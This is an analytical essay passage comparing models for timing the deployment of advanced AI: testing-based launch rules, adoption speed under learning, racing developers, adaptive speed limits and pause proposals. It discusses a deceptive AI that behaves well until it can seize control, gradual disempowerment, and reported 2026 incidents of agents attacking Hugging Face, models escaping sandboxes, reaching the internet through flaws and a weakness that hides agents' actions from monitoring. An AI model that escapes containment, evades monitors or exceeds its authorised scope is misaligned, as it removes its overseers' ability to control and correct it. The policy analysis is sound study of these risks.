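Bostrom's last and most complicated model adds this kind of learning to a single launch. When AGI becomes available, nobody knows how dangerous it is. The risk could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent with equal probability, so the average is 50. Safety research then lowers the risk, quickly at first and then more slowly. Each time research has cut the risk by another 20 per cent, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

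A single test is weak evidence. By the first test, the average risk is 40 per cent. The decision-maker's estimate falls to about 24 per cent if the system passes and rises to about 64 per cent if it fails. A very dangerous system can pass by luck. The tests are also rare. If AGI is available today and research later slows to 5 per cent a year and then 2 per cent, the first four tests come after about two months, seven months, 20 months and six years.

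Bostrom computes the best rule for launching by working backwards from the end of the schedule. Under this rule, the decision to launch or wait at each moment depends on the test results so far and on how fast research is still making the system safer. The table shows the average length of the resulting pause for different levels of actual initial risk. The second column gives the yearly fall in risk from ordinary research, both before AGI arrives and after the early burst of progress.

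| Years until AGI | Ordinary research | True risk 1% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.4 years | 2.7 years | 4.9 years | 7.3 years | 8.9 years |
| 0 | 10% | 1.6 years | 3.2 years | 4.8 years | 5.8 years | 6.1 years |
| 5 | 5% | 1.1 years | 1.7 years | 3.1 years | 4.7 years | 5.5 years |
| 5 | 10% | 4.7 months | 1.3 years | 3.1 years | 4.8 years | 5.6 years |
| 10 | 5% | 5.1 months | 10.5 months | 1.8 years | 3.1 years | 3.9 years |
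| 10 | 10% | 3.9 months | 9.2 months | 1.2 years | 1.5 years | 1.7 years |
| 20 | 5% | 3.9 months | 9.2 months | 1.1 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | 10% | None | 1.9 months | 3.4 months | 4.5 months | 5.4 months |

A fixed date would make people wait equally long for a safe system and a dangerous one. With tests, they wait several times longer for the dangerous one in most rows. Bostrom also compares the testing rule with the best pause people could choose without tests, again on average across the seven possible risks.

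| Years until AGI | Ordinary research | Pause without tests | Pause with tests | Risk at launch without tests | Risk at launch with tests | Gain in expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3.90 years | 5.05 years | 22.9% | 20.6% | 3.58% |
| 0 | 10% | 6.30 years | 4.23 years | 15.4% | 16.9% | 2.95% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.30 years | 3.23 years | 20.2% | 17.3% | 1.31% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.50 years | 3.03 years | 15.1% | 11.5% | 1.71% |
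| 10 | 5% | 1.30 years | 2.05 years | 15.7% | 14.8% | 0.37% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.30 years | 1.09 years | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0.45% |
| 20 | 5% | 1.30 years | 0.93 years | 9.4% | 9.6% | 0.28% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.30 years | 0.25 years | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.06% |

In the second row, testing makes the average launch more dangerous but still leaves people better off. Without tests, they would wait 6.3 years even for a nearly harmless system. With tests, they launch such a system after about a year and a half, and they accept a slightly higher risk of catastrophe in exchange for fewer ordinary deaths.

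Testing makes almost no difference in the last row. Bostrom describes the seven values as the risk on the day AGI arrives, but the launch risks he reports fit only if the values are today's risks, which research then lowers for up to 20 years. On that reading, even a system with a 99 per cent risk today has a risk of about 12 per cent when AGI arrives, so a test result seldom justifies a much longer or shorter pause.

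Bostrom says the gains look small partly because he assumed that tests would be rare and insensitive. He says real tests could also show researchers what to work on. But testing is valuable, he adds, only if decision-makers are willing and able to let the results affect deployment, as the trial in the city also showed.

Unlike that trial, though, his tests are harmless and happen before the launch. In a gradual rollout, people would learn much of what they know by using the systems, so they would be exposed to the danger while they learned.

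### When time is the teacher

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. Each sector of the model economy uses either an old, safe technology or a new one that improves faster. In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20 per cent chance that the new technology leads to a disaster, such as mass disinformation or crippling cyberattacks. If a disaster does come, it arrives after 20 years on average and damages every sector using the new technology at the time. Half of those sectors cannot switch back.

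People in this economy learn from the absence of bad news. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming has fallen from 20 per cent to about 8, and after 40 years to about 3. If the two technologies suit a sector equally well, it should adopt the new one when

N − O > μλη·[O/(ρ − g₀) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − g₁)]

- N and O are what the sector produces with the new and the old technology.
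- μλ is the chance per year that disaster strikes, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back.
- δ is the yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of N.
- ρ is the discount rate, and g₀ and g₁ are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

The left side is what the sector gains this year by adopting. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck, since a stuck sector suffers the damage and gives up everything it could have produced with the old technology. Irreversibility is the only reason to wait in this model. If every sector could switch back, η and the right side would be zero, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive.

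Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should start with the least dangerous sectors and speed up as people become more confident. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 per cent, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

People should take longer to adopt a more capable technology because it does more damage after a disaster. Also, when the technology grows nearly as fast as people discount the future, delaying it a few years reduces its total value only slightly. Adoption of the faster-growing technology should still start earlier. By the paper's formula, the first sector should adopt it after about nine years, compared with 18 for the slower one.

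The result depends on how people learn. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the number of sectors using the technology doesn't affect how quickly a disaster comes to light, because people can recognise many kinds of misuse without widespread adoption. They acknowledge that early adoption might instead help people learn or make a disaster more likely. They also assume that people survive the disaster and can partly reverse it, whereas extinction would leave nobody to switch back.

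### When only use teaches

Joshua Gans (2025) changes this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. (He is not Li Gan, who wrote the hazard model.) Gans finds that if people discover harms only through real-world use, they should generally adopt AI faster, so that they discover the harms sooner and can react. The case for faster adoption is stronger if they can reverse it.

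A small change to Acemoglu and Lensman's example shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose a hidden disaster comes to light at a rate proportional to the share of sectors using the technology. If every sector uses it and nothing goes wrong, the chance of a disaster falls from 20 per cent to 10 in about 16 years. If a tenth of sectors use it, the same fall takes about 160 years. If none do, the chance stays at 20 per cent, so a society that waits for it to fall before adopting the technology will never adopt it.

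The right assumption depends on the danger. Waiting can be enough when the knowledge comes from laboratory research, or when a few early users would reveal a slow side effect. Detecting rare failures requires widespread use. If an AI system makes a disastrous mistake once in a million uses, it takes about three million uses to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. A pilot project with a thousand uses a day would take about eight years to reach that number, while a product with a million uses a day would take about three days.

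Some problems also arise only when other people and machines react to a new system. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine competing AI assistants that make phantom restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people cannot get a meal although many tables are empty. Each assistant does what its designers intended, so testing each one alone would not reveal the problem.

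In another of their examples, the problem appears only after prolonged use. Radiologists who rely on AI may gradually lose the ability to read scans without it, and then stop catching errors that the AI misses. A hospital could not discover this from a laboratory test or a week of heavy use.

Trivedi and colleagues also warn that a society can get stuck in a bad pattern that is hard or impossible to leave because people have built habits and infrastructure around it. This weakens the case for rapid adoption, since using a technology widely enough to reveal a problem may also make the problem harder to undo.

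Internal testing may already teach people something important about loss of control, the danger that dominates the timing models, as the attack on Hugging Face did. Misuse and the effects of dependence are harder to study that way. Bostrom recognises this when he says that one possible drawback of a pause is that the world would miss the chance to adapt to living with weaker AI.

If people can learn what they need to know while waiting, learning works much like safety progress in Bostrom's model, and a single launch date can still make sense. If they can learn it only through use, postponing the first release also postpones the learning. They should then start early with small, reversible deployments and delay later, when they know what to look for.

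### A limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026), by two other MIT economists, Koh and Sanguanmoo, models both kinds of learning at once. In the model, a technology is either good or bad, and a company chooses how far to develop or deploy it in each period. Moving to a higher level reveals information, and so does staying at the same level while time passes. The company can stop but cannot return to a lower level.

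The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it takes more risk than society would like because it suffers less of the harm or captures more of the gains. The regulator does not know what the company will learn or how quickly. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the rule that works best in the worst case is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator sets a ceiling for each period and changes later ceilings as evidence arrives. Below the ceiling, the company may do as it likes and pays no tax.

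The ceiling is the level the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself. This works because the company errs only towards going too fast. If a risk-loving company stops below the ceiling, it has probably learned something worrying or wants to keep the option to stop until it knows more, and society gains from its caution. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, with a finite number of levels, this is the only such rule the regulator would never later have reason to replace.

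Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), considered only learning by doing. It recommended combining a fixed tax on risky research with a hard limit on experimentation, and found that the results could be arbitrarily bad without the limit. When people also learn from the passage of time, the limit must be adjustable.

Bostrom's launch rule closely resembles an adaptive speed limit with only two levels, off and on. With many levels, no single decision is the launch. The regulator has to keep deciding how much further the technology may go, and fixing a date in advance would mean ignoring what people learn along the way. The result still holds if safety research can turn a bad technology into a good one over time, which is the main reason for delay in Bostrom's paper.

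However, Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the ceilings should be, who should set them, and how anyone would enforce them. In June 2026, the month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight. Their reasons were that stronger systems had not caused significant harm and that continued scaling had taught people a great deal.

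### One decisive trial

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), would not find several harmless years very reassuring. People can learn from a weak AI's mistakes because they survive them. But at some point a system will be strong enough to take control, and the method for keeping it safe has to work the first time. A gradual rollout approaches this test in small steps, but the test still happens only once. They therefore want nations to ban advanced AI, although Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay.

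The disagreement is about how much success with a weak system should reassure anyone. Suppose today's methods have a 50 per cent chance of failing on the first system able to take control. The table shows how far that chance falls after successes on weaker systems, assuming that any method that would work on that first system also works on the weaker ones.

| Chance that a bad method works on a weak system anyway | Chance of later failure after one success | After ten successes |
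|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Almost zero |
| 90% | 47% | 26% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

The calculation treats the ten trials as independent, which is optimistic because similar systems may share the same hidden fault. In the last row, no amount of experience with weak systems helps. That row could describe an AI that wants to take control but behaves well until it can succeed. People who followed Acemoglu and Lensman's reasoning would then draw the wrong conclusion, because they would treat the absence of a disaster as good news when the disaster could not have happened yet.

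People who expect gradual progress reply that the first system able to take control would be only slightly stronger than the last one that could not. Researchers would already have studied a similar system, and they would have better tools than today, including AI systems nearly as capable as the one being studied. They could test a system in a staged setting where it seemed able to take control, or look inside it for signs that it planned to. Their methods would have to keep working through a series of small increases in capability, rather than a single jump from chatbots to superintelligence.

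This is a good reply to the claim that people would face the decisive trial without practice, though it does not remove the trial. A heart patient cannot repeat a fatal operation, but the surgeon's experience with similar operations still matters a great deal.

How much practice on earlier systems helps depends on the pace of progress and on what changes between systems. If capability jumps inside a laboratory, researchers may have had only a few days to study a similar earlier system. A small gain in capability might also let a system do something quite new, such as recognise when a setting is staged. Gan assumes that half of early safety knowledge stops applying, but Yudkowsky and Soares fear the worse possibility that the most important part will stop applying.

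The attack on Hugging Face gives some support to the more hopeful side. The agents attacked before they were strong enough to take over the world, so people got a warning they survived. But we can learn little from it about systems that might behave better because they understand their situation better.

If a gradual rollout includes a decisive trial, much of Bostrom's structure still applies, because one step carries the irreversible danger and people must choose when to take it. Earlier releases affect that decision by saving lives, adding hazards and teaching researchers, but they do not replace it.

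Even then, people may not know which release will be the first able to take control. Suppose it could be any of the next 40, and people are willing to pause for two years in total. If they divided the time equally, each release would get about 18 days of extra study. If they could narrow the candidates to five, each would get nearly five months. Better measurement of what a system can do would therefore be valuable even if it did nothing to make the system safer.

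### Losing control without a decisive event

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation even if AI improved in small steps and no system ever tried to seize power. Nothing in this danger corresponds to the operation in Bostrom's surgical comparison, to which Jan Kulveit also objected.

Economies, governments and cultures depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to pay for labour. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and staff. This dependence gives institutions a reason to look after people, in addition to the pressure people apply by voting or choosing what to buy.

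If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge will lose business to those that don't. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. People might try to use the government to protect their place in the economy, but the companies could spend their growing wealth on influencing policy and public opinion, so each loss of human influence makes the next one harder to resist.

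None of this requires an AI that disobeys, so every individual system could pass its safety tests. The broader signs could be reassuring too. In Kulveit and colleagues' simple model of automation, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task. They also describe a milder outcome, in which people remain prosperous but have little say over the economy. In the worse outcome, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

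People could pass a point of no return without noticing, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that people make all the important economic decisions today, that they hand over a tenth of their remaining share to AI each year, and that they can reverse the process only while they still make at least half of the decisions. They would lose that ability after about six and a half years, but no visible event would mark the change. They would discover the threshold by trying to turn back and failing. Starting a year later would delay the loss by a year, but it would make people no safer unless they used that year to protect their influence.

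*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a related danger in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. Choosing a good date for that event would help very little if society were already too weak to survive it.

Other researchers doubt that the process would run so smoothly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the mechanisms in two such scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, and points out that such accounts assume, openly or not, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. This is a substantial assumption, because a technical stall, a serious accident or a political backlash could give people years to change the rules. The slow integration that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would give them more time.

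Why would people let this happen if their AI systems still obeyed them? They could ask the systems to warn them and help protect their influence. Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition punishes anyone who holds back, and that making each AI do what its designers intend is not enough. This is persuasive for a single company but less so for a country, since governments sometimes forbid profitable practices. The argument depends on governments losing the motive to act before voters demand action, and nobody knows which would come first.

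### Where the point of no return falls

A point of no return is a stage after which people can no longer stop or reverse the process. Where it falls determines whether people can still choose a date.

If society can no longer turn back once the first system able to take control arrives, people have to choose when to take a single irreversible step, as in Bostrom's model. This is true whether they fix a date or follow a launch rule.

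Competition or dependence might instead make the rollout impossible to stop once it begins. The first release would then be the last real decision, even if that release were harmless. This is the rollout with a fixed shape, where people choose only the starting date. But they would have to judge the safety of the strongest system before releasing the weakest.

Irreversibility can also be limited to one sector. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a sector that cannot switch back does not prevent the others from waiting. Hospitals might adopt AI this decade, for example, and armies much later or never. A single adoption date for all sectors would be too late for some and too early for others.

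With gradual disempowerment, there may be no start date worth optimising. Millions of ordinary decisions, many of which also benefit people, together take away their ability to turn back. People can still decide how much to hand over to AI, how quickly, and which institutions must be able to work without it. A later start helps only if it changes those decisions.

Misjudging whether people can stop after the first step could greatly reduce their life expectancy. In the earlier example of stopping halfway, taking the first step now gives about 1,215 expected years of life if people can hold back the second, but only 567 if it follows at once. Taking both steps together in 11 years gives about 875. Starting now is better than waiting only if people are at least 48 per cent sure that they will be able to stop.

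## Who sets the timing when there is no launch day?

Holding back a dangerous step requires someone with the power to do it. In a single-launch model, whoever chooses the launch date has that power. In a gradual rollout, at least five decisions replace the launch, and no one person makes them all.

| Decision | Who makes it | What people can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Training a stronger system | The developer | They can stop the run and delete the system, but the researchers keep what they learned |
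| Using it inside the company | The developer | They can switch it off, but not undo the damage it has already done elsewhere |
| Releasing it to selected customers | The developer, sometimes after talks with a government | They can withdraw access |
| Releasing it to everyone | The developer | They can withdraw a system that runs on the developer's computers, but not one that others have downloaded |
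| Adopting it at work | Thousands of companies, hospitals and public bodies | They can go back while they still have the staff and skills |

Developers largely control the danger, which can begin during training or internal use, before anyone outside has a say. They have much less control over the benefits, most of which come when other organisations, such as hospitals, adopt the system. Those organisations can refuse to use AI but have no control over the safety of the next training run.

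A government could step in at any of these points, but it might not get to make the final decision. Under one proposed US framework, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate frontier systems before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the centre could not block a release, and that developers could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Companies will go on deciding the pace of AI until a government does, although OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic processes should decide it rather than any single laboratory or company.

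Even someone who controlled all five decisions could not find a date that suited everyone. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. In his basic model, with a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, someone with 10 years left to live should want the launch in about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years.

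### Why rivals go too early

Competition can make all of these dates unreachable. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan considers two developers who could each deploy AGI. The one that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Their payoffs depend on five quantities:

- V is the value of AGI if it turns out to be safe.
- S is the share of that value that goes to the follower.
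- π is the probability that AGI is safe. After τ years of safety research it is 1 − exp(−λτ), where λ is the speed of that research.
- D is what each developer loses in a catastrophe.
- I is what it costs to deploy.

The leader can expect

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the follower can expect

SπV − (1 − π)D

A developer would rather lead than follow when the leader's payoff is larger. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both, so it cancels and leaves

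V > I/[(1 − 2S)π]

A worse catastrophe gives a developer no stronger reason to let its rival go first, because coming second does not protect it from the leader's mistakes.

A planner who cared about both developers would count the loss twice and deploy only when πV is greater than 2(1 − π)D + I. An invented example shows how this affects the deployment date. AGI is worth 100 and costs 10 to deploy, and the winner takes everything. Catastrophe is certain without safety research, and each year of research lowers the risk by a tenth.

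| | If a catastrophe costs each developer 100 | If it costs each developer 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two developers race | Deployment after 1 year, at 90% risk | Deployment after 1 year, at 90% risk |
| One developer, with no rival, breaks even | 7.6 years, at 45% risk | 23.8 years, at 8% risk |
| A planner for both developers breaks even | 11.4 years, at 30% risk | 29.9 years, at 4% risk |

In the first column, the race ends after a year, and each developer can expect to lose 90. Both would have lost nothing if neither had deployed. Tan calls the range in which developers deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". The bottom row probably understates the problem, because it gives the earliest time at which deploying is better than never deploying, and a planner looking for the best date, as Bostrom does, might well wait longer.

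The race gets worse if each developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Going first then seems to protect the world, and the gain from going first rises by D, the harm from a catastrophe, times the difference in safety. If the difference is five percentage points and D is 1,000, going first is worth an extra 50. In this case, a larger D makes both developers hurry more. Tan sees this reasoning in the public statements of Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk.

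Developers cite competition as a reason not to wait. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) notes that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and that its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said then that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on.

Tan proposes changing the developers' payoffs. In the first column of the table, guaranteeing the follower 43 per cent of the prize would delay the first deployment from one year to 11.4 years, the planner's date. A regulator could also require a deposit that developers forfeit if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. To have the same effect, the deposit would have to be twice each developer's loss from the catastrophe, and Tan admits that no one could post that much when the catastrophe is global ruin.

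The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that somebody will deploy whatever happens, so Tan's developers only compare going first with going second. If both could wait, a developer would compare deploying with not deploying, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan discusses a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which both sides hold back once the expected harm exceeds the advantage of being first. He replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way.

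### When rivals can see each other stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, begin with this exchange and ask what it would take for both sides to stop.

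In the model, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Advancing risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and the hazard depends only on how far the leading firm has gone. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

A firm that is level with its rival wants to advance as long as advancing alone would raise its profits at a yearly rate higher than the hazard. Beyond that point, it would rather stop if the other firm stops too. If each firm can immediately see what the other does, either can stop and expect its rival to do the same. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the race then never goes beyond that point. They also prove that it goes at least as far as a firm would go if its rival had never started.

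Suppose that two firms divide a fixed market, and that a firm that is level with its rival could increase its profits by 10 per cent a year by advancing alone. The annual risk of disaster starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a year. The race then lasts at most ten years, and if it lasts that long, the chance of disaster is 39 per cent. If the firms divide the market according to a standard formula for contests, the race lasts at least about five years, with a 13 per cent chance of disaster over that time. Two firms that stay level gain nothing by advancing, because the market does not grow. Both would do best to stop on the first day, but neither will do so while it can still gain by advancing alone.

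This is still much less bleak than Tan's result, because the danger eventually makes the firms stop. But they have to see each other stopping. If each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, it may keep racing because it expects the other to, until disaster is certain. The same happens if each thinks the other is probably the kind of firm that never stops.

Better monitoring does not always help. If firms trust each other only moderately, faster news can make each wait for proof that the other has stopped, when both would otherwise have stopped at once. Stopping becomes safe for both again only when the news arrives even faster.

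A gradual rollout makes some of this easier because companies can see each other's public releases within hours, though not each other's training runs or how rivals use their systems internally. If companies' internal systems become far more capable than the ones they release, rivals can no longer respond to each other step by step, even though the public may still see a gradual rollout.

### Rules for the pace

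Several people proposed in 2026 to regulate the pace of AI instead of choosing a launch date. In September, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* summarises his case that slower gains in capability could give safety research, which today's models have made far more productive, another year or two. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators do not slow development by themselves, but they could let rivals see what each is doing, which matters a great deal in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

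Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, went into more detail in *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out four rules the US government could impose.

| Rule | What it fixes | What can still vary | What somebody has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | All computing power serves customers | How fast development resumes afterwards | That nobody trains or improves a frontier system |
| Compute floors | For example, at least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research | The risk at each stage | How companies use their chips |
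| Lag on research models | AI research uses only models that finished training at least nine months ago | The risk, and how much computing power goes to research | Which models the researchers use |
| Monthly risk cap | For example, at most 1% existential risk per company per month | How long development takes, and so the total risk | The risk itself |

Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable, so companies would have to publish the results and most of the code from work that counts toward the compute floors. Any company that used this share of its compute to improve its own products would then also help its competitors. Companies might find other loopholes, such as buying training data that an outside firm had generated with their model, and the AI Futures Project would ban such purchases.

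The nine-month lag would slow development most if AI had become very good at AI research. People who doubt this will happen could accept the rule because they would expect it to make little difference. The rule would also let the public use each new model before the company could use it to build the next one.

The AI Futures Project thinks a well-run risk cap would be best. It would reward a company for withdrawing a misbehaving system or choosing a safer design, and it would slow development most in the later stages, when the group thinks extra time is most valuable. But outside assessors would have to estimate the risk, and companies would press them for low estimates. A hostile government could also use the assessors' judgments to punish a company it disliked.

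The cap is also less strict than it sounds. If three companies each ran a 1 per cent risk every month, the total risk would reach 40 per cent in about 17 months. Even this cap might be hard to meet without a long delay. In Gan's scenario, a regulator could guarantee both a similar cap and a delay of no more than a year only if safety research were at least 57 per cent as productive as he assumes.

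None of these rules sets a date for superintelligence. A pause or compute floors give customers more of the computing power, which could bring benefits sooner while slowing the growth of capability. That combination is impossible in a single-launch model.

A rule that requires developers to wait before release can reduce the time they spend on safety. In Qi's model, two firms compete to release first, and both release earlier than would be best for society. Suppose each would release after 24 months, and a regulator requires a six-month review during which nobody may change the system. The firms submit their systems after 18 months and still release after 24, but with six months less work on safety. A minimum safety standard avoids this, because firms cannot meet it by submitting early.

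Qi's paper is a preliminary draft that has not been peer reviewed, and its result depends on work stopping completely during the review. Still, the result is a reason to worry that a review with a deadline and no power to refuse, like the one the Institute for Security and Technology describes, could work more like Qi's compulsory delay than like a safety standard.

### The pauses of 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its restricted environment, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. The same month, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

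OpenAI stopped again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and covered both training and internal use of the company's frontier models. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before restarting on 1 October.

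OpenAI therefore based the timing of its restart on a test result, much as Bostrom recommends for a launch. But OpenAI also designed the test and decided when it had passed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had separately found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both organisations it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this by 22 October.

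OpenAI also held back a finished model. In late September, Reuters cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This protected the public from a bad release, but not from the dangers of internal use.

These events count against the strongest reading of Tan's model, in which a frightening accident has little effect on a race. Companies did stop without a treaty or a law, but only for days or weeks. Bostrom calls this burning a lead, and he puts the leading developer's advantage at a few months. Nobody has yet shown that they are willing to stop long enough to fall behind.

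### When a pause leads to a jump

Bostrom prefers this kind of pause because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He has more doubts about a government moratorium, and still more about some forms of international ban. He lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire.

A pause might come too early, achieve nothing, and make people less willing to stop later. Work might move to less careful countries, or to the military if the rules exempt national security. Countries that signed a treaty might cheat or accuse each other of cheating. To enforce the treaty, governments might build a system of control that pushes society towards totalitarianism. A temporary pause might also become permanent if the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to want to wait.

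For a gradual rollout, the most important item on the list is the sudden catch-up after a pause, which Bostrom attributes to an "overhang" of unused computing power and methods.

In Gan's scenario, a two-year pause would turn a gradual rollout into something much closer to a jump. Computing power doubles every six months, so developers would have 16 times as much when the pause ended. Gan assumes that four times as much computing power makes research twice as fast, so their research would go four times as fast. A company that used to produce a stronger system every three months could then produce one about every three weeks, even without better methods.

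The AI Futures Project's pause does not remove this problem. It lets companies keep earning money from customers, which makes a pause easier to accept, but they can spend that money on more chips. Gan suggests that a developer could avoid a jump by using only a small part of its computing power when it resumes. But in a race, each developer would have to trust its rivals to do the same.

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if an agreement between the United States and China collapsed, the two countries might race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. His group therefore wants both countries to destroy any data centres built after the agreement if it breaks down. This would remove most of the extra hardware, though researchers would remember any better methods they had found. It would also require each government to give up its newest data centres just when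 it feared that the other was racing ahead. The plan would be much more credible if each side could disable the other's new data centres.

His stronger reply to the worry that work would move elsewhere is that about 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare and inspect. The initial equipment for checking them would cost less than 10 billion dollars, and a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. The AI Futures Project adds that a slowdown in the United States alone would also slow China, because the American models available for Chinese companies to copy or steal would be less capable. It would slow China less than the United States, so a pause by one country still has to be short.

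Kokotajlo does not think a short pause would be enough. He expects that researchers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes start training again with a different design. A few months of testing might also miss faults that a system hid. He is not sure that even ten years would be enough, so he wants people to be able to extend the pause indefinitely, as his group's plan allows, if they still cannot make superintelligence safe. Bostrom, by contrast, fears that a pause might never end.
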